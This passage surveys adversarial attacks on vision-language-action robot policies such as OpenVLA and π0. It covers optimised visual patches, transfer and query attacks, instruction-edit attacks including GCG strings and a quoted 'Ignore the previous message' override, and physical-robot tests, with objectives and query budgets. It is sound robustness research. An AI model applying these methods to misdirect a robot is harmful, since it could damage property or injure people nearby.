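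The attack stops nearly every task with a NAD of only 8.5%. Guo and colleagues had already found that adding noise to π0's actions at 2.5% of the largest allowed value cut its success rate to 52.4%, and that noise at 5% made it fail completely. NAD and the noise levels use different scales, but both results suggest that a continuous-action model can fail when its movements are only slightly wrong.

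Tae and Lee conclude that earlier attacks failed because they ignored the denoising process. Their own UADA results do not entirely fit that account, because their reimplementation maximises the change in the finished action chunk by computing the gradient through all ten denoising updates. On the Spatial suite, it made π0.5 fail an average of 34.7% of tasks over three random starts, with a standard deviation of 46.2 points. One of the three patches must therefore have broken more than 80% of the tasks, while the other two broke few. An attack on the final action can evidently defeat π0.5 sometimes, but DRIFT does so more reliably.

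In the main experiments, the patch could take any colours. In other tests, Tae and Lee limited how far each pixel could change from its starting value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The ASR on π0 never exceeded 8.2% with a limit of 0.05 or less, but it was 97% at 0.1, or about 25 of 255 brightness levels. They interpret the jump as a sign that errors cascade once they are large enough, though a task that tolerates only small errors would produce a similar threshold. Either way, the failure of a weak patch is poor evidence that a slightly stronger one would also fail. A greyscale patch needed a limit about twice as high, but it reached an ASR of 100% and blended into the dark gripper.

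### A gripper that closes too early

The robot failed in a similar way in all five Spatial episodes that Tae and Lee traced. It closed its gripper within the first seven control steps, after 3.8 on average. Without the patch, it kept the gripper open until it reached the bowl at about step 46. The robot carried out five actions from each chunk before processing a new image, so the command to close must have come from the first or second chunk. The arm then travelled 40.6 cm on average with its gripper shut, and its closest distance to the object averaged 18.6 cm.

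Tae and Lee looked for a cause in the model's attention weights, which determine how much each part of the input contributes to the processing of another. On one task, 1.7% of the attention from the word "bowl" to the wrist image normally fell on the area under the patch. With the patch in place, the share rose to between 28% and 33%. If attention were spread evenly over the image, it would be 3.5%. This shows that the patch competes with the bowl for the model's attention, but it does not explain why the gripper ends up closed. The patch lies over the gripper in the image, so the model may also have misjudged the gripper's state, but Tae and Lee did not test this.

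### JPEG compression

The supplement includes a simple countermeasure, compressing each image as a JPEG before the model receives it. Compression discards fine detail, which optimised patches often depend on. At quality 75 and above, DRIFT still caused 75% to 100% of tasks to fail on Spatial and Object and 38% to 94% on Goal. At quality 50 and below, its ASR on those three suites fell to between 0% and 12%. On Long it levelled off at 16% to 21%, even at the strongest compression. Clean success ranged from 71% to 100% across the settings, so compression sometimes lowered performance even without an attack.

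An attacker who knows about the compression can include it in the optimisation. When Tae and Lee did this at quality 50, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 28.7%. This is still far below the rate without compression, but the result comes from one adaptive attack, and a more persistent attacker might do better.

### Sturdy architecture or weak attacks?

DRIFT shows that flow matching does not protect π0 or π0.5 in simulation from an attacker who has the model's weights. Tae and Lee ran 100 episodes per suite for each of three random starts, which is more than enough to tell 99% from 4%. The main uncertainty is whether the attack would work on a physical robot, because they pasted the patch into the same pixels of a simulated wrist image every time. A sticker on a real gripper would also stay almost still in the wrist camera's view, so the fixed position is fairly realistic. But glare,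 blur and printing errors would alter its colours, and a second camera might see it too.

Access to the weights matters a great deal. Pang and colleagues made patches using only the public vision-language model that π0.5 was built from, and π0.5 still completed 92% to 94% of tasks, about the same as with a random patch. They attribute this to both the smoothing effect and the extensive retraining that separates π0.5 from the earlier model, but they did not test the two separately. Retraining seems the more likely explanation, since DRIFT defeats the same refinement process when it has the right gradients. A DRIFT patch made for π0 also made π0.5 fail only 8.9% of its tasks, which suggests that each model is vulnerable to different patterns.

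It is still unclear whether flow matching is harder to attack than other ways of producing actions, and one result suggests it may be easier. *One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests patches placed under objects in LIBERO scenes on π0 and on OpenVLA-OFT, the version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous values without flow matching. A random patch lowered π0's success rate from 93% to 76%, and OpenVLA-OFT's from 96% to 88%. A DRIFT patch made on a third model lowered the rates to 35% for π0 and 55% for OpenVLA-OFT. The third model also generates actions by denoising, so its patches may work better against π0. The random patch doesn't have that bias, but it also lowered π0's success rate more.

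OpenVLA's fragility in the earlier tests may therefore be due more to its single camera or its training than to the absence of flow matching. A fair test would attack two models that differ only in how they generate actions, with full access to the weights and an objective suited to each. π0 and π0-FAST are close to such a pair, but Guo and colleagues compared them only under unoptimised disturbances.

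## Can an attack work without access to the robot's own model?

When a company keeps its model's weights private, an attacker cannot compute the gradients that nearly all the attacks above depend on. The attacker can still develop an attack on a model they do have (the surrogate) and transfer it to the robot's model (the victim). The other option is a query-based attack, in which they submit many images to the victim and use the actions it returns to work out how to change the patch. If neither method works well, the results on OpenVLA matter little for a robot whose maker publishes nothing.

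Even when a model's weights are private, an attacker may still have its public vision encoder or an earlier version of the policy.

### Attacking the vision encoder

EDPA, the attack by Xu and colleagues, needs the weights of the victim's encoders but not those of its language model or action generator. Let pᵢ be the encoder's vector for position i of a clean image, p′ᵢ the vector for the same position once the patch is in view, and wⱼ the vector for word j of the instruction. With N positions and M words, the attacker maximises a weighted sum of two terms:

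L_patch = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(cos(pᵢ, p′ᵢ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(cos(pᵢ, p′ₖ)/τ) ]

L_align = (1/NM) Σᵢ Σⱼ | cos(pᵢ, wⱼ) − cos(p′ᵢ, wⱼ) |

The constant τ sets how sharply the first term separates similar vectors from dissimilar ones. That term grows as the patched vector at a position becomes less similar to the clean vector there, compared with vectors from elsewhere in the image. The second term grows whether the match between image and words gets stronger or weaker. In the main experiments, the first term had a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.2.

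When made with the victim's own encoder, the patch caused OpenVLA to fail in every trial. Averaged over the four LIBERO suites, the failure rate was 65% for OpenVLA-OFT and 46% for π0, compared with 14% and 19% with a random patch. To imitate an attacker without the final weights, Xu and colleagues then made patches using each victim's base model, before it was fine-tuned on LIBERO. The failure rates fell to 75% for OpenVLA, 30% for OpenVLA-OFT and 24% for π0. They report these as rises of 50, 27 and 9 points over clean input, but the rises over a random patch are only 28, 15 and 5 points.

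The patches transferred better across tasks than across models with different weights. Patches made from recordings of the Spatial suite caused OpenVLA to fail every trial on the other three suites.

### Features that several models share

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, optimised a patch for transfer from the start. Lu and colleagues presented the attack, UPA-RFAS, at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026. Its premise is that different VLAs represent an image in similar ways, so that a linear map A turns the surrogate's features into the victim's, apart from a small remainder. If a patch moves the surrogate's features by Δz and the victim's by Δg, then

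‖Δg‖ ≥ σ_min(A) · ‖Δz‖ − ε

where ε bounds the change in the remainder and σ_min(A) is the smallest factor by which A scales any direction. A large enough movement in the surrogate therefore guarantees some movement in the victim, provided σ_min(A) is not close to zero.

The evidence only partly supports this premise. A linear map explained about 65% of the variance in the victim's features, and the best-matched directions in the two feature spaces were almost perfectly correlated. But the guarantee depends on the worst-matched direction, which those correlations do not measure. The guarantee also covers only changes in features, and a robot can still complete its task when its features change somewhat.

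The main objective pushes the patched image's features away from those of the clean image. Before each round of patch updates, the attacker adds a faint change to the image that weakens the patch's effect, then optimises the patch to overcome it. Another term draws attention from the instruction's words to the patch, and a further one pulls the patch's features towards phrases such as "pick up" and "left". The feature objective contributed most in Lu and colleagues' tests. Removing it raised the victim's average success rate from 61.5% to 85.75%, while removing any one of the other components raised it by at most two percentage points.

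The patch cut success to 0.5% on OpenVLA, its surrogate. It cut success from 98.25% to 5.75% on a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four suites together, while the best older attack cut it to 41.25%. On versions trained separately on each suite, the patch cut success from 97% to 43.5%. OpenVLA-OFT is a fine-tuned OpenVLA, so these target models are closely related to the surrogate.

π0 is not a relative of this kind, and its success rate fell only from 92% to 86%. The best older attack left it at 88.5%, a difference that chance could easily produce over 400 trials. Lu and colleagues give no random-patch result for these victims. In Xu and colleagues' tests, a random patch alone raised π0's failure rate by about five points, so the optimised pattern may have contributed very little to the six-point drop.

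### Giving the robot a false arm

*VLA-Hijack* deliberately uses the resemblance between patches and robot joints. Fu and colleagues argue that every VLA has to locate its own arm first. If so, an attack on that step should work on many models. One part of their objective pushes the patched image's features away from their clean values, most strongly where the vision encoder's attention is concentrated, which they assume includes the arm. The other part makes the patch resemble an arm by pulling its features towards words such as "robot" and "claw" for five steps, then towards the average features of the real arm for the next five.

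The surrogate was the OpenVLA model fine-tuned on Spatial, which failed in every trial. Fu and colleagues report an average failure rate of 61.6% over eleven other models, but the rate varied widely among them. The three OpenVLA models fine-tuned on the other suites almost always failed. Four UniVLA models, which learn a shared representation of actions from video, failed in 74% of trials on average, compared with 7% for a random patch. Four CronusVLA models, which process several frames and output continuous actions, failed in only 21%, compared with 10% for a random patch.

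Patches also transfer from UniVLA to OpenVLA. A patch made on the UniVLA model for the Object suite caused OpenVLA to fail in 90% to 100% of trials, depending on the suite, but CronusVLA failed in no more than 25%. If all VLAs shared a weakness in how they find the arm, CronusVLA should have failed far more often, unless it finds its arm in some other way.

### Starting from the public ancestor

OpenVLA and UniVLA are both derived from Prismatic-7B, a public vision-language model. Pang and colleagues used Prismatic alone to make patches that scramble its image features and suppress internal signs of the objects named in the instruction. OpenVLA's success rate was 33.2% with these patches, compared with 49.0% with a random patch. UniVLA's was 46.0%, compared with 67.6%.

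They then attacked OpenVLA with patches made on three different vision-language models, which is the most direct test of whether relatedness matters.

| Model used to make the patch | What it shares with OpenVLA | OpenVLA's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prismatic-7B | Vision encoders and language model | 33.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Language model only | 43.8% |
| PaliGemma-3B | A SigLIP-type encoder only | 48.7% |
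| None (random patch) | – | 49.0% |

Most of the transfer disappears when the models have different vision encoders, even if they share a language model. The recordings used to make the patch matter much less. Patches made from BridgeData V2's real-world images left OpenVLA at 32.9%, almost the same as patches made from LIBERO.

Attacks on π0.5 did not work better when they were made on a more closely related model. Patches made on PaliGemma, the model it was built on, had almost no effect, as the previous section described. A UADA patch made on OpenVLA, a more distant relative, did more harm, lowering π0.5's success rate to 82.9%, compared with 94.6% with a random patch.

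### A patch under the target object

In *One Patch, Many Policies* (November 2026), Liu and colleagues extended transfer attacks to world-action models, which both choose actions and predict how the scene will change. Their surrogate, FastWAM, is one of these models. The attacker maximises the difference the patch makes to the last internal features before the model produces an action. One version measures the size of that difference relative to the clean features, and another measures only the angle between the clean and patched features.

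The patch is a 25 cm square lying under an object the robot must move. Unlike patches pasted into fixed pixels, it appears in both camera images with the correct perspective, and objects in front of it can hide it. The table gives average success rates over the four suites for the version based on relative size.

| Model | Clean | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (surrogate) | 95.5% | 62.3% | 35.3% |
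| LaWAM (world-action model) | 99.0% | 92.3% | 41.8% |
| Cosmos Policy (world-action model) | 98.5% | 86.0% | 41.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3% | 87.5% | 49.3% |
| π0 | 93.0% | 76.3% | 24.3% |

π0 did worse than the surrogate itself. Position accounts for much of the effect. With the same patch at one of three fixed spots on the table, π0 succeeded in 50% to 77% of trials and OpenVLA-OFT in 75% to 86%.

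An attacker can also choose which object the robot mishandles. Liu and colleagues took six tasks with two movable objects and put the patch under the second. The robot completed the task in only 10 of 300 trials, and in 87% of the failures it had already handled the first object correctly. This gives less control than a targeted attack because the attacker can't choose what the arm does. The test had no random patch for comparison, so some of these failures may come from having any large, strange pattern under the second object.

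### Why do some patches transfer and others fail?

These studies disagree partly because they measure their results differently. The table below puts most of the transfer results on one scale. Its last column shows the share of the robot's successes with a random patch that are lost when the optimised patch replaces it. UPA-RFAS is missing because its transfer tests had no random patch.

| Attack | Surrogate → victim | Relation | Failures, random patch | Failures, optimised patch | Successes lost |
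|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDPA | OpenVLA, base → fine-tuned | Same base model | 46.7% | 75.1% | 53% |
| EDPA | π0, base → fine-tuned | Same base model | 19.4% | 23.9% | 6% |
| VLA-Hijack | OpenVLA → UniVLA | Same ancestor | 6.9% | 73.6% | 72% |
| VLA-Hijack | OpenVLA → CronusVLA | Unclear | 9.6% | 21.1% | 13% |
| Pang and colleagues | Prismatic → OpenVLA | Direct ancestor | 51.0% | 66.8% | 32% |
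| Pang and colleagues | PaliGemma → π0.5 | Direct ancestor | 5.4% | 6.4% | 1% |
| Object-associated patch | FastWAM → OpenVLA-OFT | Different designs | 12.5% | 50.8% | 44% |
| Object-associated patch | FastWAM → π0 | Different designs | 23.8% | 75.8% | 68% |

Large differences remain on this scale. Within the OpenVLA family, attacks transfer better between related models, but the π0 and π0.5 rows show that being related does not guarantee transfer. The FastWAM rows show that attacks can also transfer well between quite different designs.

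DRIFT, the attack on the first denoising step, shows the same mixed pattern. When Tae and Lee moved a patch from π0 to π0.5, it caused failures on between 0.4% and 8.9% of the tasks that π0.5 could otherwise do, compared with 6.5% for a random patch. Both models descend from PaliGemma, and that shared ancestry alone should have produced a higher rate. Patches moved from π0.5 to π0 caused failures on 24.7% of tasks, though the larger size of the π0.5 patches may explain some of the difference.

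The objectives alone cannot explain the poor transfer in the original experiments. DRIFT optimises a patch against the velocity predictions of one action expert, which another model need not share. This may hinder transfer, but the DRIFT patch that Liu and colleagues made on FastWAM and put under the target object transferred well to π0. UPA-RFAS also did much better in this set-up, leaving π0 at 49.0%, against 86.0% in Lu and colleagues' own test. A large patch close to the object the robot is reaching for probably makes transfer easier, but Liu and colleagues also changed the surrogate, so the two effects are hard to separate.

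The similarity of two models' features after all their training is probably a better predictor of whether a patch transfers between them than their shared origin. This would explain why π0.5, which was heavily retrained, resists patches made on PaliGemma, while OpenVLA remains vulnerable to patches made on Prismatic. Researchers could test this by measuring feature similarity across many pairs of models and comparing it with how well patches transfer, keeping the patch's size and position fixed.

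### Learning from the robot's actions

An attacker who can query the victim does not need a related model. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents DURA, an attack that needs only the actions the victim returns. It starts from an ordinary-looking picture and modifies it with a pretrained image generator, so the patch looks more like a normal object than the noisy patterns of earlier attacks do.

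Without gradients, DURA estimates a direction by trial and error. At each update it makes K random variations of the picture's compressed representation, pastes each resulting patch into recorded scenes, and measures how far the returned actions are from the attacker's target action. The estimate is

g = (1/K) Σₖ (Lₖ − b) · c · εₖ

where εₖ is the random change in variation k, Lₖ is its loss, b is a baseline such as the average loss, and c is a constant set by the noise level. Changes that made the loss worse than the baseline count positively, and those that improved it count negatively. The attacker then moves the picture in the direction opposite to g.

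This took 100 updates with 2,048 queries each, or 204,800 queries for one patch. OpenVLA predicts about six actions a second, so that many single predictions would take over nine hours, and testing each variation on several scenes would take longer. In a separate test of different query budgets, the failure rate rose from 49% with 128 queries per update to 100% with 2,048.

| Access | OpenVLA: failures | π0-FAST: failures |
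|---|---|---|
| No patch | 23.5% | 14.5% |
| Unmodified picture | 39.5% | 20.8% |
| Queries only | 86.0% | 100% |
| Full weights | 100% | 100% |

On π0-FAST, a transferred UPA-RFAS patch caused failure in only 26.0% of trials, little more than the unmodified picture did. Querying the model clearly worked better there. But both attacked models output tokens, and a flow-matching model would be harder to query because its output also depends on the random noise it starts from.

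Query access is also demanding, because the attacker must feed the model chosen images and read the exact numbers it returns, hundreds of thousands of times. That might be possible for someone who owns the same robot or rents the model through an online interface, but not for a passerby with a sticker. The model's operator could also notice so many similar requests, whereas a transfer attack gives the operator nothing to notice until the patch appears in front of the camera.

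### Seeing only the start of a task

An attacker may also know the model but see little of the task. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker only the first 10 to 40 frames of a trial, so the patch had to keep working in frames the attacker had never seen. They placed the patch where the model's attention was strongest, and optimised it to shift attention away from the objects named in the instruction and to distort the arm's path.

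With 40 frames, the attack success rate on OpenVLA ranged from 72% to 90% across the four suites, against 46% to 62% for UADA. The comparison may understate UADA's effectiveness, because all the attacks had only 50 optimisation steps and UADA's original tests used 2,000. A patch placed at the peak of the model's attention may also cover the target object, which would cause some failures regardless of the patch's pattern. This attack still uses the victim model's internal attention and gradients, so it cannot be used directly against a private model.

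### What about closed commercial policies?

None of these experiments attacked a closed commercial policy. The researchers ran every target model themselves and simulated a lack of access by not using its weights to optimise the attack. Even the targets built by a company (π0, π0-FAST and π0.5) have published weights.

A closed policy could be easier or harder to attack than these models. Pang and colleagues' method requires the attacker to know which public model the policy came from, and they acknowledge that concealing this would make the attack much less useful. Extensive private training might also protect a closed policy, as it seems to have protected π0.5. But keeping the weights secret would do little to stop DURA if customers could submit their own images and read the resulting actions.

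## Can changed wording alone misdirect a robot?

An attacker can also target a VLA through its instructions without going near the robot, for instance by altering the text on its way from a user's phone. Users can accidentally cause failures too, by phrasing a request differently from the training data. Researchers have tested meaningless strings found by an optimiser, short edits that still read like instructions, and paraphrases that keep the original meaning. All three can produce similar failure rates, but those rates don't always mean that the model made a mistake. For example, if an edit changes "red mug" to "blue mug", a robot that picks up the blue mug has correctly followed the instruction it received.

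### Optimised strings

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is a white-box attack developed to make chatbots answer requests they would otherwise refuse. It adds a string of tokens to the request, uses gradients to find token replacements that would make the desired reply more likely, keeps the best one, and repeats. Jones, Robey and colleagues adapted it to robots in 2025 as RoboGCG. *When Alignment Fails* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2025) calls RoboGCG the first text attack designed for VLAs.

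The adaptation is simple because OpenVLA is a language model whose reply consists of action tokens. The attacker replaces the desired sentence with the desired bins. For an added string s and seven target tokens a\*₁ … a\*₇, the standard loss is

L(s) = −Σᵢ log p(a\*ᵢ | o, ℓ + s, a\*₁ … a\*ᵢ₋₁)

where o is the image and ℓ the original instruction. The loss falls as the target movement becomes more probable. TMA, the patch attack that forces a chosen value, uses the same kind of loss but changes pixels instead of words.

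An optimised string used against a chatbot has to overcome training that taught the model to refuse harmful requests. OpenVLA has no such training, because it learned by imitating demonstrations in which the robot always carries out the request. Someone who controls the instruction can therefore simply type a harmful one. An optimised string is mainly useful for producing movements that no ordinary sentence would, or for getting past a filter that looks for harmful requests.

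Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) repeated RoboGCG on three models in *AttackVLA*. It succeeded in 79.1% of trials on OpenVLA, 6.9% on SpatialVLA and none on π0-FAST. They counted a success only if the arm stayed still for the entire trial, so the effect usually lasted throughout on OpenVLA. But freezing is probably easier to sustain than movement, as with the altered images that stop a robot, so the result doesn't show how long a string could keep steering an arm as its view changes.

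Under this strict measure, a string that made π0-FAST drop every object would still score 0%, so the zero doesn't show that the model was unaffected. Li, Zhao and colleagues attribute the differences between models to their action tokenizers. OpenVLA's simple bins may well be easier to target, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers also class SpatialVLA's tokenizer as binning-based.

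### Changing words, and then the image too

Yan and colleagues tested a wider range of text changes on OpenVLA as part of a set of attacks called VLA-Fool. They ran ordinary GCG and four versions that restrict replacements to particular kinds of words. They also tried adding fixed text, which requires no access to the model. The table gives average failure rates over the four LIBERO suites.

| Change to the instruction | Failure rate |
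|---|---|
| GCG, any tokens | 79.2% |
| Vague references ("the object") | 74.1% |
| Changed colours, sizes or materials | 56.4% |
| Negations and comparisons | 52.3% |
| Blurred positions ("between" becomes "near") | 39.9% |
| Random code added at the end | 82.3% |
| "Ignore the previous message" added at the end | 71.3% |
| Hostile role added at the start | 40.5% |

The results table has no row for unmodified instructions, but Kim and colleagues' figures put OpenVLA's failure rate without an attack at 23.5% on average and 46.3% on Long. The hostile role, which told the model to overturn the table, produced a lower failure rate on Long, 41.5%, so it may have had no effect there. Several of the word changes also alter the task. For example, a robot that obeys "do not open the drawer" will fail a test that checks whether the drawer is open.

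The suite's joint attack alters both the image and the text. Its objective measures how much the match between image and words changes, and is the second term of EDPA, the attack on vision encoders. The joint attacks caused failure in 96% to 100% of trials on average. But a patch on the robot's arm caused failure in every trial with the instruction unchanged, so these results give no evidence that changing the words adds anything to a strong visual attack.

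### An attacker that learns to edit

In *SABER*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to edit instructions. It needs no gradients from the robot's model. It can replace words, add typos or insert clauses, using at most four tool calls and 200 character edits per instruction. Reinforcement learning rewards it when a task that succeeded with the original instruction fails with the edited one, and penalizes conspicuous changes.

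They trained this attacker against π0.5 on seven tasks from each LIBERO suite, then tested it on the other three from each with six models, including π0.5. Average success fell from 93.9% to 73.3%. The loss was 48.9 percentage points on Goal, 15.5 on Long, and 8.9 on both Spatial and Object. π0 lost more than π0.5 (26.7 points against 16.7), so the edits transferred to models the attacker had not trained against. The patches in the previous section often failed to transfer, perhaps because each model represents images differently. Every VLA here takes instructions in English, and a changed word can mislead them all in the same way.

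Two other attackers, trained for different goals, lengthened the action sequences by 55% and increased constraint violations by 33%. These violations include collisions, excessive force and joints pushed past their limits. Wu and colleagues count them per trial, so some of the increase may come from longer trials.

It is less clear how small the edits were. "Put the bowl on the stove" has 25 characters, so a budget of 200 edits is enough to replace it several times over. For the attacker that causes task failure, the paper reports an average of 13 edits across the victims, but about 76 in a separate test on π0.5. Even 13 edits can swap one object's name for another. The reward is based on whether the robot failed the original task, not on whether the new instruction still describes that task, and Wu and colleagues don't report checking that the meaning was preserved. Some of the 48.9-point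 loss on Goal may therefore come from the robot following a different instruction.

Training the attacker also made little difference to how far π0.5's success fell. An untrained GPT-5 mini with the same tools lowered it by 14.5 points and the trained attacker lowered it by 16.7, a gap of little more than one trial out of the 60 run per model. But the trained attacker made less than half as many character edits.

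### Honest paraphrases

Each LIBERO version of OpenVLA learns each task with one fixed instruction, and the benchmark tests it with the same instruction. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword the instructions while keeping every object, position and goal. One paraphrase lowered OpenVLA's success rate on LIBERO-Spatial from 85.6% to 47.6% over 250 trials. In a breakdown by type, substituting words lowered success by 14.8 percentage points, typing errors and odd capitals by 28.8, and restructuring the sentence by 48.0.

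One of the researchers judged that 78 of the 240 paraphrases used in the tests changed the task. With those excluded, each loss stayed within its original margin of error, so inaccurate paraphrases don't explain the result.

Newer models did better. OpenVLA-OFT lost 10.4 points on Goal and π0.5 lost 7.2, and neither had a clear loss on any other suite. Seven VLAs lost between 22 and 52 points on *LIBERO-Para*, a separate benchmark of paraphrases (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026). OpenVLA-OFT lost about 33. These losses were probably larger because LIBERO-Para also rewords object names, which Li, Tan and colleagues left unchanged.

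Changing an object's name can greatly change a policy's success rate. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, found that π0.5 turned on a simulated stove in every trial when told to "switch on the stove", but in only 2% of trials when told to "switch on the hot plate". Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered its success rate by 56 percentage points. In another case, writing "pepsi" instead of "Pepsi" raised success by 44 points. These are extreme cases because Watts and Cui searched for such pairs. With natural rewordings of tasks from its fine-tuning data, π0.5 still succeeded 93.6% of the time. Convoluted wordings of such tasks lowered its success rate from 97% to 47%.

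Another test used 392 requests from people who had watched a video of each task but had never seen the standard instruction. π0 succeeded in 23.0% of trials with these requests, compared with 36.1% with the standard instructions. The gap is uncertain because each of the 12 tasks had only one standard instruction. This version of π0 had already been trained on rephrased instructions, and that training had not removed the problem.

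In a more controlled test, Li, Tan and colleagues trained OpenVLA further on the same Spatial demonstrations with 210 paraphrased instructions. Its success rate on paraphrases not in that training reached 83.6%, compared with 56.4% for a control that received the same extra training with the original sentences. The model still used its instruction, because it succeeded in only 2.8% of trials when given the sentence for another task. This is strong evidence that training on fixed sentences causes much of the fragility. The researchers did not test whether the same training protects against an optimised string or a learned attacker.

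### Does reliance on vision protect a model?

Some researchers argue that VLAs mostly ignore their instructions and act on what the camera shows. If so, changing the text should do little. In one example from *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a model told "fdsgfdsgsd" still put the salad dressing in the basket, along nearly the same path as before. When Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed the instruction in *When Vision Overrides Language*, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 69.1% of trials, π0.5 in 51.7% and π0 in 18.5%. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a model trained without instructions completed 44.6% of trials on 24 simulated household tasks, close to the 47.8% for a model that received them.

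Other results suggest that wording does affect performance. Random sentences lowered the success of all four policies tested in *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), and Zhou and colleagues themselves report severe sensitivity to slight paraphrases.

Much of the disagreement comes from averaging over different tasks. In Goal, ten tasks share one scene, so the model can identify the right one only from the instruction. In Object, it can often infer the task from the scene. Li, Tan and colleagues measured how much models depend on the instruction by giving them the one for a different task and calculating the share of successes lost. The table shows their figures for π0.5 beside those from the other two studies.

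| Suite | Success with no instruction | Successes lost with another task's instruction | Drop under SABER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 68.2% | 27% | 6.7 points |
| Object | 56.6% | 67% | 0 points |
| Goal | 10.2% | 100% | 46.7 points |
| Long | 71.6% | 39% | 13.3 points |

SABER did by far the most damage on the suite where π0.5 depended most on its instruction. The Object results don't fit this pattern exactly, although each SABER figure comes from only 15 trials. Dependence on the instruction also varies between models. When given the wrong instruction, OpenVLA-OFT lost only 2% of its successes on Object, whereas the original OpenVLA lost at least 97% on every suite. The original OpenVLA, which researchers have attacked most, is therefore unusually dependent on the wording of its instruction, and its results probably exaggerate the danger to models that depend on wording less.

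Reliance on vision therefore gives some protection, but mainly in scenes where the model has learned only one task. A real kitchen is more like Goal, since the same counter and objects allow many tasks.

A model can also respond to a word without connecting it to what it sees. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a case in which the word "red" triggered a learned downward movement regardless of where the red object was. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues asked six models for a different object in a familiar scene. OpenVLA-OFT and two others still went to the original task's location. π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 went to where the requested object had been during training, even though it was now somewhere else. An attacker who knew the training data might therefore be able to send the arm to a predictable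 spot by changing a single noun, though nobody has tested this as an attack.

When Fang and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT new but feasible instructions in familiar scenes, it completed the requested task in 0.4% of trials and the old training task in 78.6%. A model whose behavior depends so little on its instructions would be hard for an attacker to misdirect with text, and just as hard for a user to correct.

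## Do the attacks work on physical robots?

Several laboratories have made real robots fail with printed patches, textured objects and camera interference. When they also measured performance without an attack, the robots lost on average between about half and nearly all of their usual successes. But the most striking results in these papers often come from simulation, and few of the physical trials tested an ordinary pattern or object in the same place for comparison.

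### What changes outside simulation

A printed patch looks different as the viewing angle and lighting change, and on a real table the robot's arm or another object often covers part of it.

Viewpoint matters most for a camera on the robot's wrist, because it moves with the arm. A flat patch viewed from 60° off straight-on looks half as wide. *Beyond the Patch* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared a flat pattern with one wrapped around a three-dimensional object, both optimised to draw a simulated gripper towards them. At viewing angles below 10°, the flat pattern succeeded in 73% of trials and the object in 78%. At 70° or more, the rates were 11% and 34%.

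The usual remedy is expectation over transformation, in which the attacker optimises the patch's average loss over random changes in its angle, distance, brightness and sharpness. This makes the finished patch depend less on any one view, but the gain can be modest. In *Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a flat patch made this way caused a real Franka arm to fail in 50% to 57% of trials, compared with 41% to 51% for a patch made without these variations.

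Dimmer or brighter light seems to weaken the attacks less than changing light does. On a real Fetch robot, the objects that Lee and colleagues made caused failure in 60% to 77% of trials under normal light and 60% to 73% under dimmer or brighter light. When light from a monitor kept changing, the rate fell to 50%. Covering 40% to 70% of the object lowered the failure rate to between 50% and 57%. In another occlusion test, reported in *TRAP* (2026), a printed patch served as a tablecloth with objects standing on it. The robot carried out the attackers' task instead of its own in 19 of 50 trials with one optimisation method and 17 of 50 with another.

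New camera images also help a robot recover. Wang and colleagues designed a 2026 attack that had access only to the start of each task. In their simulations, OpenVLA typically recovered from a UPA patch made under the same restriction. Lee and colleagues also saw recovery when they optimised a texture only to make the robot's actions as wrong as possible. The hand veered off, the object left the wrist camera's view, and the policy got back on course, so only 15% of simulated trials failed. A texture that attracted the hand stayed in view and caused 82% of trials to fail.

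Lu and colleagues, who made the UPA-RFAS transfer patch, point out that trajectory smoothing and mechanical redundancy in real hardware partly compensate for bad commands. The robot still failed in all three of the physical trials they describe.

### Steering a robot that corrects itself

Recovery is a bigger obstacle for an attacker who wants the robot to complete a different task. Suppose the user asks for a toy bee and the attacker wants the robot to pick up a watch. The older method records the robot picking up the watch, then optimises a patch so that the model outputs the recorded actions when given the user's instruction. But the robot soon drifts off the recorded path, so the recorded actions no longer fit. For example, if the hand is 5 cm to the left of the watch when the gripper closes, the robot misses it.

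*Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called TRACO. TRACO runs the robot with the current patch and records the positions it reaches. For each position, it queries the same model with a clean image and the attacker's instruction to get the actions that would lead to the watch from there. It then adjusts the patch so that the model outputs those actions under the user's instruction, and repeats the process. The optimisation concentrates on the point where the robot first strays from a successful run of the attacker's task, but keeps earlier points in the loss so that fixing the grasp doesn't spoil the approach.

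In simulation, TRACO raised the share of trials in which the robot completed the attacker's task from 47% to 85% when the attacker could faintly change every pixel. With patches, it raised the share only from 47% to 54%. The physical test used an SO-101 arm running StarVLA's GR00T policy, with the printed patch on a wall. The robot picked up the watch in 8 of 15 trials with a TRACO patch and in 4 of 15 with the older method, a difference that chance could easily produce.

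Both results are still good evidence of targeted control. Without a patch, the robot picked up the bee in all 15 trials, and a pattern that only distracted it would be unlikely to send it to the watch. In simulation, random noise almost never redirected the robot. However, the attacker needs the model's weights and a separate patch for each pair of tasks. The control is also fragile. In simulation, paraphrasing the user's instruction cut the redirection rate from 73% to 20% for one model that writes out its reasoning.

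### Textures on three-dimensional objects

An attacker can make a pattern less dependent on viewpoint by covering a whole object with it. In March 2026, Lee and colleagues did this against a small image network that a reinforcement-learning program had trained to reach for a soup can. It takes no instructions, so it is not a VLA, but the method carries over. They looked for the texture

T\* = argmin over T of E[ L(T; r, θ, φ) ]

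where r is the distance from the hand to the object, θ and φ are the viewing angles, and E averages over many such views. The loss L falls as the hand turns towards the object and moves closer to it. A further term in L shifts the regions that most influence the policy's output from the soup can to the object.

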